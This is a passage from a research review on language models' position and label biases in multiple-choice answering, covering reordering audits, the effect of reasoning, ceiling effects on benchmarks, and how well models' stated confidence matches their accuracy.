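A better test would measure how close two options are for the model itself. Ok and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's two leading options in the original order, for 41 open models, and checked whether a small gap predicted that the model's choice would flip when the options were rotated. When a question with a flipped choice was compared with one without, the flipped one had the smaller gap 85% of the time for the median pairing of model and benchmark. The link also held among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so a tendency to flip on questions that models often get wrong doesn't fully explain it. This is still a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes the flips.

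Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, controlled the evidence directly by having twelve models choose between investments and varying each investment's expected return and standard deviation. Such a choice has a correct answer only when one investment is better on both counts, and the models did reject plainly worse options. Moving an investment to another place on the list changed how strongly a model preferred it, but changed which investment the model preferred only when the two were nearly equal in value. This result is close to what the evidence-plus-bonus model predicts, and the experiment used a graded scale of evidence, which the three Italian levels lack.

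### Hiding the question

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* removed the question text and showed the models only the four answer options. Its material was a bank of 11,990 questions that Ukraine uses to examine candidates for appellate judgeships.

However, the options themselves can reveal the answer. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from Ukrainian law, so a model that knows the law could pick it without seeing the question. A model that always picks the same slot could also score above chance if the right answer is in that slot more often than in others. The study therefore had to separate the effect of recognisable content from that of slot preference.

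It first removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had answered correctly from the options alone in at least five of eight random orders, which left 8,128 questions. Given only the options for these, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the difference came from its preference for A, which it chose 92% of the time and which was the right answer to 29% of the questions. A model that chose slots at Llama's rates and ignored the text would score 28.7%, so the text of the options added only half a point. GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly over the slots and scored 51.5%, about 26 points above the score expected from its slot preference alone.

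The second method avoids the uneven answer key altogether. It took 400 of the questions and put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn, keeping the wrong answers in the same relative order. Let $q_j$ be the rate at which a model picks slot $j$. If the text of the options plays no part in the choice, then the model's accuracy when the right answer is in slot $j$ is simply $q_j$. The model always picks some slot, so the four accuracies must add up to 1:

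$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right answer in slot } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

Their average is then 25%, however lopsided the preference. Anything above that comes from content.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
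| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |

Sonnet picked the last slot 45% of the time and the first slot 8% of the time. It chose the right answer 65% of the time when that answer was last and 12% when it was first. Its average accuracy of 35.7% is clearly above chance, so the content of the options also affected its choices. Nova Pro's average could be due to chance. A user who saw only the order with the right answer last could easily mistake Sonnet's 65% accuracy for legal knowledge.

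Sonnet was a much more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a strong slot preference when evidence is missing isn't confined to small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, however, chose the four slots almost equally often on the larger set, with shares between 24% and 26%, and scored barely above what its slot preference could produce. It may have been choosing almost at random, or it may have kept choosing particular wrong options wherever they appeared. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it showed each question's options in only one order.

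The study did not repeat the four-slot test with the question visible, so it shows how models choose when they have little information, but not how much of Sonnet's preference would remain if it could see the question. The Italian experiment makes that comparison, though with weaker models and cruder levels.

### Letter or place

Zheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that models' bias toward certain options comes more from the options' letters than from their positions. They based this on how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer, measured as the standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points.

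Shuffling the letters left the measure nearly unchanged, at 5.1. If the model had been favoring positions, shuffling should have largely averaged out the differences between letters. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option in full lowered the measure to 1.0. Both results suggest that the model was favoring particular letters rather than positions.

The second experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the letters, because removing them also changes how a model answers. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, which is a different task from choosing a letter. They also call the remaining position bias "quite irregular". Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and for two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

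*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* favours position over letter as the explanation for Sonnet's tendency to avoid the first slot, based on a test that replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or with digits. If the letter A caused the tendency, new labels should have changed it. Sonnet picked the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The labels did affect how often it picked the last slot, which was 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits.

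Zheng and colleagues had tried a similar swap on GPT-3.5, using lower-case letters and digits as labels. They also found that this did not reduce bias much, but they took the result as support for label bias. This kind of result can support either conclusion because the new labels still ran in order, so a model that favors the first option could be responding to its label or its position.

Separating the effects of label and position requires putting the labels out of order. Satla and Nagaraj did this with 60 public reasoning questions. In one version, they changed the labels and left the options in place. In the other, they moved the options along with their labels. The table gives the changes beyond those from repeating the same prompt.

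| Group of model versions | Extra answers changed by new labels | Extra answers changed by new places |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, temperature 0 | 6.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 newly added versions, temperature 0 | 11.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 13 versions, default temperature | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Where there was a noticeable effect, an option's position mattered somewhat more than its label. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and each question was relabelled only once and reordered only once, so the fairest reading is that both matter.

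In their tests where no option was better than the others, the first option's share differed detectably from a quarter in 477 of 711 sets of choices. It was above a quarter in 266 of these and below it in 211, so models avoided the first option about as often as they favored it.

Two other experiments support the idea that position affects the choice. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given long lists of options increasingly picked early ones, even when the numbering ran backwards. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that when models wrote questions, removing the option letters made them put the correct answer first more often, the opposite of what a pure letter preference predicts. But writing a question may involve different habits from answering one. Labels seem to matter too, since *ABCD* (2026) found that results varied less when the labels had little meaning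 of their own.

The 2023 conclusion that labels dominate therefore doesn't hold for models in general. Labruna and colleagues present their results as evidence that place matters more than label, but A always came first in their main experiment, so those results can't separate the two effects. None of these studies varied letter, place and strength of evidence together, so they can't show whether a model falls back on letter or place as the evidence runs out. The difference matters less to someone checking an answer, because rotating the options under a fixed row of letters exposes either bias, while relabelling exposes only one.

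### Earlier verdicts as a cue

Factors other than position can also determine a model's choice when every answer is equally valid. When Satla and Nagaraj asked 43 model versions for any whole number from 1 to 10, without listing the options, 38 gave 7 most often. On average, a version gave its most common number in 94% of its replies.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also change a choice. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation, and ten times after each of several histories containing 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The histories were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. They looked like the model's own past verdicts, but in the main experiment Temkit had written them.

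The histories shifted the rate of "no" verdicts by about 5 percentage points on average, and the most common verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Temkit reports an overall Cohen's $d$ (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) of −0.17.

Temkit measured uncertainty from the models' own behaviour, unlike Labruna and colleagues. If a model gave the same verdict every time in fresh conversations, Temkit counted it as certain about that item. $d$ was −0.15 for those items and −0.36 for items where the less common verdict made up more than about a fifth of the fresh replies. The difference is larger in percentage points, with average shifts of about 4 and 13.5.

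A researcher's judgment of which items are hard is a poor substitute for this measurement. The model gave the same verdict every time on 79% of the items Temkit had labelled ambiguous. The "medium" and "high" levels in the Italian study could contain similar mismatches.

As with a slot bonus, a constant pull would be enough to shift uncertain items more than confident ones. If a history adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "no", the probability of "no" rises from 50% to 62% on an uncertain item, but only from 99% to 99.4% on a confident one.

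Temkit's formula and text give opposite directions for the shift in verdicts, so the size of the shift is more reliable than its direction. Evenly split histories shifted verdicts about as much as one-sided "no" histories, so imitation of the majority can't fully explain the effect. For two models, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, and the shift shrank to between a sixth and two fifths of its former size. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the earlier judgments, and less from the length of the conversation.

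Evidence from real runs is more limited. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in sequence, with their own earlier verdicts as the history. In one ordering, the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, so the rate of "no" would have risen along the sequence anyway. It rose from 7% to 100%, with no significant overall shift compared with fresh conversations. When good and bad items alternated, the overall rate did shift, but there was no drift along the sequence.

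Temkit also varied where five one-sided verdicts appeared in a 50-turn conversation. Placing them at the start, at the end, or throughout had almost the same effect on the two models tested. Earlier verdicts therefore appear to be a separate cue from slot preference, and reordering the options would not reveal their effect.

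## Reordering audits: how large the bias is now and whether reasoning removes it

The experiments that hide a passage or a question show how models choose when they have little information. A reordering audit measures position bias on questions the model can read in full, which are the kind people mostly ask. The auditor puts the correct answer in slot A on every question and records the model's accuracy, then repeats the test with the correct answer in B, then C, then D. A model that chose by content alone would score the same all four times, so the usual measure of bias is the gap in accuracy between the best slot and the worst.

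Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly regardless of option order and picks the first option on the other 20. It scores 100% when the correct answer is always first and 80% when it is never first, a gap of 20 points.

The accuracy gap between two orders can understate how many answers depend on order. Ok and colleagues point out that the gap can't exceed the share of questions whose answer changes. It can be much smaller, because a question that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong.

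### The gap in small and large models

Yining Li and colleagues ran a large audit of this kind for *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 56,168 English prompts made from MMLU. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and also included GPT-5.2. Each model either answered directly or wrote out some reasoning first, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the gap between the best and worst slot, in percentage points.

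| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

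The smallest model lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without the worked examples, the gap between the two positions was only 15.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can add a bias of their own, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

They conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias, but their figures show this mainly between the smallest model and the rest. The other seven models have average gaps of 3.8 to 8.2 points across the four settings, and Qwen3-32B has the smallest, below both DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. When the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B's gap was almost twice that of Qwen3-8B.

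Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap more consistently. Without worked examples, telling the models to think step by step narrowed it for six of the eight. GPT-5.2's gap did not change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's small gap doubled. With worked examples, reasoning narrowed the gap for every model except GPT-5.2, whose gap rose from 2.2 points to 8.1.

The gaps were often larger in other languages. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test on 1,425 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language, while DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 in all five. (A best-minus-worst gap is above zero even for an unbiased model whose answers vary at random, so a point or two on a sample of this size means little.)

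If a model is less sure of its answers in a language it knows less well, a fixed slot bonus would decide more of them. That could explain why Qwen3-1.7B's gap was two to four times as large outside English, but it doesn't explain well why a model would handle Japanese and Chinese evenly and fail only in Arabic. Exact-match scoring may account for some of the odd values, because it marks a reply with no readable option letter as wrong.

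### Reordering against repetition in newer models

Ok and colleagues tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. They asked for a one-letter reply in each of the four rotations, then sent the original order a second time to see how many changed answers were due to random variation.

| Model | Answers that changed when the prompt was repeated | Answers that changed when the options were rotated |
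|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Of the three models, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer detectably more often when the options were rotated, by about four percentage points. A fifth of its answers changed with the order, but most of these would probably have changed anyway, so attributing all of them to position would overstate the bias. Ok and colleagues found no significant preference for any slot in the three models, though their test was conservative.

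On these questions, position has little measurable effect on recent models. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for questions the models can't answer.

### Does thinking longer help?

Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as "nearly immune" to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two models from one company, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, each tested with thinking on and off. Thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across answer positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking, and it was lower overall with thinking on. This is decent evidence that reasoning doesn't make position bias worse on MMLU, but two models are a small sample for a claim about reasoning models in general.

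By contrast, Xiao Wang (2026) found in *More Thinking, More Bias* that longer reasoning correlated with stronger position bias in 12 of 13 configurations, even after controlling for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, so length accounted for about 1% to 17% of the remaining variation in bias.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared the same model with and without thinking, whereas Xiao Wang compared long and short reasoning. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions directly, knows 70 and picks the first slot on the other 30. With reasoning, it solves 22 of those 30 fairly quickly. It thinks at length about the last 8, fails to solve them and picks the first slot. Reasoning has cut the gap from 30 points to 8, and all the remaining bias is in the longest answers. In this example, the long reasoning doesn't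 cause the bias; both occur because the model finds those questions hard.

Controlling for accuracy doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is only a rough measure of doubt. A model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. The link Ok and colleagues found between close options and flips held even among questions a model always got wrong.

Other work suggests that hard or conflicted questions do produce longer reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* reports that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning contradicts that guess. The order of the options may also affect length directly, since Ebadian and colleagues found that a model thought longer in one order than the other on research proposals it judged correctly in both.

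*Value Leakage* (2026) examines a different bias, the influence of a model's own values on its numerical estimates. Longer reasoning was correlated with less bias in most models, including Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine estimation questions. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, so the first estimate could have affected both length and bias. The paper therefore advises against reading the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias. The same caution should apply when longer reasoning is correlated with more bias.

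Xiao Wang's stronger evidence comes from an intervention that made a model resume its reasoning from different points. As those points moved later, the share of continuations that shifted to the model's preferred position rose from 16% to 32%. This evidence is stronger because it compares what happens after different amounts of reasoning. However, only long reasoning has late points to resume from. Unless the early and late points come from the same answers, the late ones will come disproportionately from hard questions, and question difficulty could again explain the rise.

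A cleaner test would give one model the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort, with the answer options in every order. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) ran a similar test on six other biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). In 12,350 calls to seven models, the reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and bias did not reliably fall as a model used more reasoning tokens.

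Kraishan also found that asking for more reasoning doesn't always produce it. GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 tokens whether the limit was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. Researchers who record only the requested effort could therefore report that reasoning has no effect without having varied how much the model reasoned.

### Reasoning needs something to work on

Under the evidence-plus-bonus model, reasoning could reduce order effects by shrinking the slot bonus. It could also find more evidence, leaving fewer questions close enough for the bonus to decide, but this would not help when there is no more evidence to find.

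*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tests that case. A step-by-step prompt lengthened Claude Sonnet 4.6's average reply from 4 tokens to 619. Its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5% when the legal question was visible and from 34.3% to 38.8% when it was hidden, though the second change is small enough that it could be noise. These scores come from a single order of the answer options, so they don't show whether Sonnet's strong preference for the last slot weakened. They suggest that reasoning resolves doubt only when the prompt contains something to reason about.

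The investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied often have no correct answer. They used a regression to separate the difference between the two options' logits into a part explained by return and risk and a constant bonus for the first option. They estimated that bonus for four small models with and without chain of thought. The percentages are the implied chance that a model picks the first of two equally attractive investments.

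| Model | Bonus without reasoning | Bonus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (54%) | 2.63 (93%) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 (59%) | 1.52 (82%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (67%) | 2.13 (89%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 (58%) | −1.14 (24%) |

Chain of thought made the preference for the first option much stronger in three of the models. In Qwen 3 8B, it turned a mild preference for the first option into a stronger preference for the second.

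These increases don't necessarily mean that position decided more choices. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which also increases the weight on return and risk. If every part of the logit difference tripled, the bonus would triple too, but greedy decoding would pick the same investments. The logits also come after the chain of thought, when the model may already have settled on an answer. But rescaling can't explain why Qwen's preference reversed, and reasoning didn't bring the bonus closer to zero in any of the four models.

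*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between types of question. Reasoning models were much more resistant to changes of position on factual questions than when judging which of two answers people would prefer. They tended to favour the last option. The paper attributes this to their training data, which puts reasoning first and the conclusion last, so a later option looks more like a conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not specifically a reasoning model, had much the same preference, so training data shared within the DeepSeek family may matter more than reasoning itself.

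Together, the results suggest that reasoning reduces position effects mainly by helping models work out the answers to more questions. No study here has tested this directly by holding a model's uncertainty fixed while varying how long it reasons.

### Why an easy benchmark hides the bias

Suppose the options rotate so that each one appears in every slot. Ok and colleagues prove that the slot gap is then exactly

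$$\text{gap} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{gap among the questions that flip}$$

Questions that don't flip are right in every order or wrong in every order, so they add nothing to the gap. If 30% of a model's answers flip and accuracy on those questions varies by 40 points between slots, the gap is 12 points. If only 3% of a second model's answers flip, with the same 40-point variation, the gap is 1.2 points. The second model looks ten times less biased, but it is just as biased on the questions where order matters.

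Data from their 41 open models suggest that this happens in practice. Across pairs of model and benchmark, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly because an accurate model has few wrong answers to flip to. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was at most 75%, a range in which accuracy doesn't limit the flip rate. Positional skew, which measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread across slots, correlated with accuracy at only −0.33. So more accurate models change their answers much less often, but the answers that do change favour particular slots only somewhat less.

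Two models with the same accuracy can have very different gaps. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses. It guesses on a fraction $u$ of questions and gets a quarter of those right on average. Its accuracy is $A = 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}u$, so $u = \tfrac{4}{3}(1-A)$. If it always guesses the first slot, the gap is $u$. If it guesses the first slot 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, the gap is $u/5$.

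| Average accuracy | Questions guessed | Gap if it always guesses the first slot | Gap if it guesses the first slot 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.3% | 53.3 points | 10.7 points |
| 80% | 26.7% | 26.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 95% | 6.7% | 6.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 99% | 1.3% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

GPT-5.2's gap of 3.6 points is therefore impossible to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. If the model were right 80% of the time, its favourite slot would get about 13 percentage points more of the guesses than its least favoured one. At 97% accuracy, the difference would be 90 points, meaning the model would pick the same slot almost every time it guessed.

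*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested whether models' accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 answered questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order, for 24,000 calls in total. Bias was statistically detectable only where a model's base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that a null result there means bias could not be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

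The upper limit depends on the size of the test. Four options have 24 possible orders, so 24,000 calls cover 50 questions for each pairing of model and subject. At 96% accuracy, the wrong answers amount to about two questions' worth. An audit as large as the one by Li and colleagues could detect a much smaller gap, but that gap would still be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it is uncertain.

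The lower limit is less convincing as a general rule. Tamba attributes it to a general processing load that hides the differences between subjects. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the options of the Ukrainian legal questions, it had a very large slot gap at an average accuracy of 36%. Strong position bias can therefore be measured at low accuracy, at least when the researcher has deliberately removed the evidence.

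*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant position bias in frontier models, but they made few errors in which a bias could appear. It compared eight models on questions from the American law school admission test in their original order and after shuffling. On the official test, GPT-5 missed one of 77 questions in the original order and two after shuffling. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, shuffling changed whether the frontier models were right on only 0.5% to 6.2% of items. The letters they chose did not differ significantly from an even spread, but when nearly every answer is right, those letters mostly follow the answer key.

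For the small models, 25% to 30% of items changed, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper takes this symmetry as a sign of random answering, but always picking the same slot could also produce it. With five options and an evenly spread key, a model that always picks the first slot would go from right to wrong on 16% of questions after shuffling and from wrong to right on another 16%, for a total of 32%. Moving the correct answer through every slot would separate the two explanations, because this model would score 100% when the answer was in the first slot and zero when it was in any other.

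An easy benchmark therefore can't show that a strong model is unbiased when unsure, because it contains too few questions that the model is unsure about. The models Labruna and colleagues tested mostly looked unbiased until they had to answer without the passage. Frontier models also remain sensitive to order on tasks they find difficult. On Ebadian and colleagues' pairs of research proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time in each order, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

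## What models say about their confidence when they are guessing

Reordering audits record which option a model picks, but not how confident it says it is. Most users see only one answer, given for one ordering of the options, so the only sign of doubt they get is the confidence the model reports. Whether this reported confidence drops when the model is guessing depends a good deal on how its developers trained it.

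### From base models to chat models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models, which have had only pretraining. The largest, built at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 billion parameters. The researchers labelled each answer option with a letter and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, even hard ones, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

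Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy also fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. They explain that on an ordinary list, a model only has to compare concrete options. It doesn't have to judge whether any of them is right, and that judgment is closer to what it would need to notice that it is guessing.

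Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 95% to 76%, so the training seems mainly to have made the probabilities too extreme. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the source of the GPT-4 results that Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed that post-training also worsened calibration in a stronger model.

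Those results concern token confidence, but in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models, including GPT-4, to write down how confident they were. On school maths problems, the models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, but their accuracy was far lower. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may have been imitating how people talk about confidence. Token probabilities were not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, their AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.522 for written confidence.

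Three years later, the best models no longer fit this description, though many others still do.

### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

The kiosk question is one of 200 multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote by hand and kept private, so that no model could have been trained on them. Fifty, including the kiosk question, are unknowable. Fifty are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*.

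Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows eight of the models and the volunteer. The last column shows the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy, $A$, as its confidence on every question. This score equals $A(1-A)$.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
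|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

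Five of the 15 models scored worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but even a perfectly calibrated model that is far more accurate than guessing can do so. For example, a model that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence scores 0.247.

The last column is a fairer comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was about as useful as giving the same number every time, and Flash-Lite's was much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini answered more questions correctly but Claude's confidence was more informative. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative.

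A model that says 25% on every unknowable question and 95% on every calculation will improve its score, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either category. The overall results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 could tell its right answers from its wrong ones on a test with only one kind of question.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst-calibrated model in the test, but its calibration depended on the kind of question. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. On the unknowable questions, it reported low confidence and was slightly underconfident, like the best models. Its severe overconfidence came mostly from the spatial puzzles and the word lookups, which look answerable and whose wording gives no sign that the model will have to guess.

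More reasoning may have helped a little. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, but the difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This favors models that refuse hard questions, since an overconfident wrong answer would have hurt their scores far more. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question.

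### When a 25% guess is right too often

On the unknowable questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that strong models usually reported 25% confidence but were right "far more often than one-in-four", which shouldn't happen if the questions are truly unknowable.

A model that always says 25% and is right a fraction $p$ of the time has a Brier score of $0.0625 + 0.5p$, so its score gets worse as it answers more questions correctly. It scores 0.1875 if it is right 25% of the time and 0.2625 if it is right 40% of the time. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't require good guesses, and lucky guesses count as miscalibration.

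With only fifty questions, a model's score could be due to luck. A blind guesser would get 12 or 13 right on average, but anything from 7 to 18 (14% to 36%) would be unremarkable. Asking the same fifty questions three times doesn't help much, since a model may repeat its guesses. Agreement between models doesn't help much either if they tend to guess the same way.

Models may also be able to guess better than chance on these questions. The wrong options are meant to be plausible, but that doesn't make all the options equally likely. If most kiosks in Madrid are green, for example, then green is a better guess than red, and a model that knows this should report more than 25% confidence in green.

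Answer options can greatly improve a model's accuracy and calibration. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on short factual questions with and without a list of four options. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 35% of the questions correctly without the options and 73% with them. Guessing at random on the questions it had missed would have raised its accuracy to only about 51%. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037 with the options, so most of its overconfidence on these questions disappeared.

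Some of the improvement probably came from recognising a half-remembered answer, which can't happen with the kiosk. But GPT-4o mini wrote the wrong options, which may have contained clues that they were wrong. Such clues can help a strong model a lot, since GPT-5.6 correctly answered about half of the filtered Ukrainian legal questions without seeing the question text.

A preference for one position could produce the same result. People who write questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle, and even a random key is uneven over fifty questions. The most common of four slots would hold about 16 correct answers on average, so a model that always picked that slot would score about 32% in every run without using any clues. ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report whether they shuffled the options or which letters the models picked. Rotating the options would show whether the advantage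 came from position or from clues.

The volunteer's reported score on the unknowable questions, 28%, is close to chance but may be wrong. The volunteer's scores in the four equally sized categories average 66%, while the reported overall accuracy is 70.5%. If the whole error is in the unknowable category, the volunteer got 46% of those questions right, and the models' advantage can be explained without any special ability. If 28% is correct, the models may have found clues that a person missed.

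### Reported confidence and token confidence

A model could have a good internal measure of doubt and still state its confidence inaccurately. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether stated and internal confidence are linked in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the model's probability for the option it picked.

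Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. This is the correlation that matters to someone deciding which answers to check. The correlation rises to 0.48 when each measure is averaged over questions and then compared across models, tasks and prompts, largely because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher confidence than base models on both measures. Among base models the correlation between averages was 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it was about zero.

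Instruction tuning made the confidence numbers that models reported less accurate. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in instruction-tuned ones. The error for token confidence also rose, from 0.13 to 0.14 before tuning to about 0.29 after it. Token confidence averaged 88% in the tuned models and was often close to 100% in the larger ones, which leaves little variation for a reported number to track.

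The reported numbers can also cluster. If a model gives 9 out of 10 to almost everything, its ratings can't follow its token confidence, however well it represents uncertainty internally. Zhang and colleagues found that ratings with more spread tended to correlate better with token confidence, though they could still be too high throughout. Newer models aren't necessarily better. The spread fell by almost half between the 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and across the two generations the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

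The prompt affects the ratings too. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, putting short remarks before the questions. Some remarks insulted the model's earlier work, some praised it, and some were nonsense, such as a claim that square circles can run faster than triangles.

| Text added to the prompt | Average rating out of 10 | Correlation with token confidence |
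|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to match the softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The increases are small, but it is strange that even criticism produced one. Nonsense also produced an increase, so tone can't be the whole explanation. The drop in correlation is more worrying for anyone who relies on the ratings. Asking the model to base its rating on its own probabilities made no significant difference.

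The base models' confidence ratings also depended on the ratings given in the prompt's two worked examples. The models' ratings were fairly varied when the examples were rated 5 and 6, but they bunched together when both examples had the same rating and shifted towards 8 to 10 when the example ratings were very high.

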